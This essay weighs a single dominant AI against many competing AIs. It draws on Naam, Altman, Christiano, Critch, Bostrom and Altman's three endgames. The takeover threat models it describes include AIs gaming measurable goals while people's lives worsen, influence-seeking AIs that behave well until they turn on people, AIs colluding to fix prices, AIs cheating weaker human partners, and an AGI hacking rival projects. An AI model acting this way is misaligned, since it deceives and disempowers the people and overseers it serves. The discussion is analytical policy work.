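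Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that such a war is the main danger of having many AIs. People could die as bystanders in a long conflict, even if many of the AIs fighting it were aligned. They concede that if lasting conflict were likely enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

Their thought experiment assumes that the AIs seek power and that people can't stop them. They mention that people could also protect themselves by never building such AIs or by finding reliable ways to detect and disable them. Either would help no matter how many AIs there were.

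### The political case for many AIs

People can also favour many AIs because they distrust whoever would control a single one. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026), a technologist and science fiction writer, compares two visions of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy developers happen to finish first and build a single AI that is safe by design. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam prefers the second because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He puts the burden of proof on those who want a single AI.

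His later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), adds practical reasons. Wide access to AI lets defenders find the flaws in their own systems. Competition between several companies makes a monopoly less likely, and open-weight models reduce that risk further. Developers could also use one another's AIs to check their own. Naam would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

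That is the main point in dispute, since many people who want tight control already believe it. The history is also less one-sided than Naam suggests. Dictatorships killed tens of millions in the twentieth century, but the First World War began among several great powers, none of which could dominate the rest. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no record of how a global singleton would behave. Checks and balances work among people partly because nobody can achieve much alone. An AI that can copy itself needs fewer allies, so its rivals would have to notice its expansion much earlier.

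Rod Deyo, one of Naam's readers, expected many AIs but saw no reason to think they would be good for people. Deyo wrote that diversity isn't always a benefit, and that a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not be safe.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a case similar to Naam's in Cheeky Pint's October 2026 interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, with John Collison. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Altman would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. His reason is that society is robust because many people keep one another in check. He used to worry that AI would lead to one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents more promising.

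A trillion AIs would restrain one another only if they didn't share the same flaws or follow one plan. Who owns them also matters. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that when Altman set out OpenAI's principles in April 2026, he offered access for everyone as the alternative to concentrated power and didn't mention competing providers. Billions of people could each have an AI while one company trained and controlled all the AIs. By November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also named competition as a safeguard against concentrated power.

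### Harm that nobody chooses

Competing AIs could harm people without any of them trying to take over. Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that AI will make it much easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they can't. Suppose a city pays for an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could prevent burglaries, or it could make them harder to report, which might be cheaper. If AIs ran most companies and public agencies this way, the official figures could keep improving while people's lives got worse, and people might gradually lose the ability to notice or correct the difference.

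Christiano also described a more sudden failure. Some AIs might learn to seek influence and behave well while this helped them. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster could then cause many of them to fail or turn on people at about the same time, when society depended on them too heavily to recover.

Andrew Critch described a slower disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand their management over to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in ways people no longer understand. Their combined activity gradually uses up what people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. Closing one company doesn't help, because another takes over its business. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the result hardly depends on which agents take part.

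Critch's story doesn't explain why the companies' owners, who also need air and water, wouldn't use their own AIs to prevent this outcome. Christiano gave one reason for optimism in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If aligned AIs start with most of the world's resources, they can copy whatever strategies the other AIs use to gain influence, and so roughly keep their share.

This works only if caring for people doesn't slow the aligned AIs down too much. Suppose they start with 90% of all resources and grow by 8% a year, while less scrupulous AIs grow by 10%. The two groups would have equal resources after about 120 years. If the growth rates were 100% and 120% a year, it would take about 23 years. Laws that imposed the same burdens on every AI would remove the disadvantage, but someone would have to enforce them.

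*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even without a slow takeover by unscrupulous AIs. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AIs replaced people in these roles, each institution would have less reason to look after people. The effects could also reinforce one another. A government that lived on taxes from automated companies would have more reason to please those companies than to please its voters, and the companies could use its support to gain more influence.

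Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Their governments can depend less on taxing their citizens, and many are autocratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a large source of income that needs few workers. Norway is only weak evidence about AI, though, because its government still needs Norwegians to do almost everything else.

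A single dominant AI company could also make people economically unnecessary. Competition makes this harder to stop, because a company or country that kept people in important roles could fall behind those that didn't. But people dissatisfied with one provider can at least turn to another, as long as they still have something to offer it.

Some risks exist only when there are several AIs. Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide them into three groups in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). AIs with the same goal can fail to coordinate. For example, self-driving cars that learned different countries' customs might get in one another's way when an ambulance comes. AIs with different goals can come into conflict. And AIs that are supposed to compete can collude, as the simulated sellers did when they kept prices high.

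Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better communication between AIs would help the cars make way for the ambulance, but it would also help sellers fix prices.

### When one attacker is enough

Having many AIs is much more dangerous than having one if any of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose developers have become good enough at alignment that each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. With one AI, there is a 10% chance of disaster. With ten independent AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned. The same calculation made ten AIs look safer when people needed only one of them to be aligned, but here all ten must be.

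Even perfect alignment might not keep people safe, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner is dangerous if the owner wants to kill people. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises this worry about the spread of very capable AIs. If a thousand people each had an AI that could start a deadly pandemic, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of using it to start one in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%.

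Bostrom examined such dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand, glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

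Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He discussed two main ways to prevent it. Governments could monitor people closely enough to stop almost any individual or small group from causing mass destruction, and some form of global governance could stop states from doing the same. He didn't claim to know that the hypothesis was true, and he recognised that both measures could enable tyranny.

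Naam uses the same point about tyranny to argue against tight control. He says that every technology has done some damage, and that the proposed solutions themselves raise the risk of totalitarianism. His argument is strong when the damage is limited, since a society can recover from fraud or a power cut, but much weaker if one attack could kill most of humanity.

A single misaligned AI is also not always enough to cause a disaster, because the aligned ones can defend people. Nine aligned AIs might find and repair most flaws in software before a misaligned tenth could exploit them. They might help less against an engineered disease, because even if they designed a vaccine in a day, factories would still need time to make billions of doses. Whether many AIs are safer therefore depends partly on the type of attack. It may be sensible to allow wide access to AI while controlling a few especially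 dangerous abilities much more tightly.

### Would competing AIs keep any human values?

Evolution gives some reason to hope that competition would not eventually turn every AI into the pure maximiser of growth that pessimists fear. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients, but thousands of species share the ocean. When one species becomes very common, those that eat or infect it do better, which limits its success. Competition among our ancestors also helped produce affection, a sense of fairness and anger at cheats, probably because these helped people cooperate. For similar reasons, competing AIs might develop values that people would recognise.

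This is most likely to happen if the AIs have roughly equal power, because otherwise the strongest can ignore the rest. They also need to gain from trade, meet often, communicate well, and remember who has cheated. It helps if they can't easily work out when cheating would benefit them, because then a general rule such as "don't steal" is worth following.

In a simple model, an AI has more reason to be honest with a partner it is likely to meet again. Suppose it earns 3 units from each honest trade. It can earn 5 by cheating, but the partner will never trust it again, and it will earn only 1 in every later round. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the two can expect 10 rounds in total. The AI can therefore expect to earn 3 × 10 = 30 by staying honest, but only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 by cheating in the first round. If the chance of another round were below 50%, it would earn more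 by cheating.

Now suppose the partner is a person who has less to offer, so each honest trade is worth only 1.2 units to the AI. Honesty earns the AI 12 units over the same 10 rounds, but cheating still earns it 14, so it would deal fairly with other AIs and cheat the person. People could be safer if other AIs refused to trade with any AI that cheated a person, but those AIs would need a reason to do so.

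The conditions might also fail as AIs become more capable. One AI could become stronger than all the others together. AIs with different goals could merge instead of continuing to trade. If AIs could read one another's thoughts, cheating might become impossible, and values that exist mainly to prevent it might disappear. A sufficiently capable AI might calculate the best time to break each promise instead of following a rule to keep them.

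Critics of the hopeful argument reply that recognisable values are not necessarily good for people. Companies have reputations and usually keep their contracts, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. Critics also distinguish an AI that values friendship for its own sake from one that cooperates because it benefits from doing so. Competition gives much more reason to expect the second kind, which will abandon its friends as soon as they stop being useful.

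Human evolution is not very reassuring either. It shows that competition can produce kindness, but not that it usually does or that AIs' kindness would extend to people. Evolution could have given a successful social species very different feelings from ours. Human cooperation developed mostly among people of fairly similar power, and people have often treated weaker animals badly.

The most practical version of the hopeful argument relies on the AIs' starting values. Developers don't have to give every AI the same values, as long as the values overlap on the most important points. If nearly all AIs objected to harming people, they would have a reason to unite against one that tried to. That would give people a better chance than relying on competition to make indifferent AIs care about them.

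### Altman's three endgames

Companies already consider the choice between one dominant AI and many in their planning. In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Other outlets have since given more detail, including The News International in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

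The first option is an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In the second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the main AI companies merge or work through one international body, which would supply its models to the participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", one company's AI learns to improve itself, and the company uses the resulting economic power to deprive its rivals of chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman favoured the regulator and called the third option "terrible".

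Both nicknames are misleading. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) explains that Hassabis's July 2026 proposal is much more modest than a merger. He suggested a standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release, with companies submitting them voluntarily at first. In 2022, Yudkowsky mentioned burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an action would be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI, and explained that he wasn't proposing it.

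The third endgame might also be hard to carry out. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that after a realistically slow takeoff, the first AGI would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, because it couldn't just destroy everyone's chips. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

The three endgames put power in different hands.

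| Endgame | Who could stop a dangerous project? | Who could stop them from abusing that power? |
|---|---|---|
| International regulator | Inspectors, with the backing of states | The states that fund and staff the regulator |
| Merged companies | The managers of the joint project | The participating governments, if they can agree |
| One dominant firm | The firm | Its own government at first, and later perhaps nobody |

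A merger would end the race between the companies that joined, but Huxiu points out that the struggle for power would move inside the new organisation. The merger would also remove a useful check, because no independent company would have models good enough to test the joint project's work.

Both the regulator and the merger need companies or governments to cooperate on a large scale. Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which path to support, but said it must not fall behind competitors in the meantime. If every company reasons this way, they will all keep racing while they wait for an agreement.

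On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so the company has sometimes been willing to slow down alone. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

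Altman has said that AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of it or if too few people control it (Revell, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, 2026). Measures against the first risk can make the second more likely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises another interview, in which he warned against concentrating power in the name of safety. He thought society should accept some limited harm in return for freedom, but no risk of catastrophe. Someone would still need enough power to prevent catastrophes.

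An international regulator could itself become a singleton. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. The IAEA has some similar powers, but it can't force a determined state to obey. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A regulator that could reliably stop even the United States or China from building a dominant AI would need far more power than any international body has ever had.

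Such a regulator would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton if it could also prevent every threat to its own supremacy. But like a world republic, it wouldn't be an all-powerful optimiser, because its members could change its goals. They could also limit it to regulating AI and leave everything else to national governments. These limits would fail if the regulator became able to override them, which would be hard to prevent if it had the world's best AI for its own use.

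The voting rules would also matter. Suppose five states vote on whether the regulator may shut down an AI project. Each state independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a justified shutdown | Chance of approving an unjustified one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

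Requiring all five votes makes abuse very unlikely but also blocks about four in ten justified shutdowns. A simple majority looks much better in this example, but only because the votes are independent. If three of the states were allies that always voted together, they could shut down their rivals' projects and protect their own.
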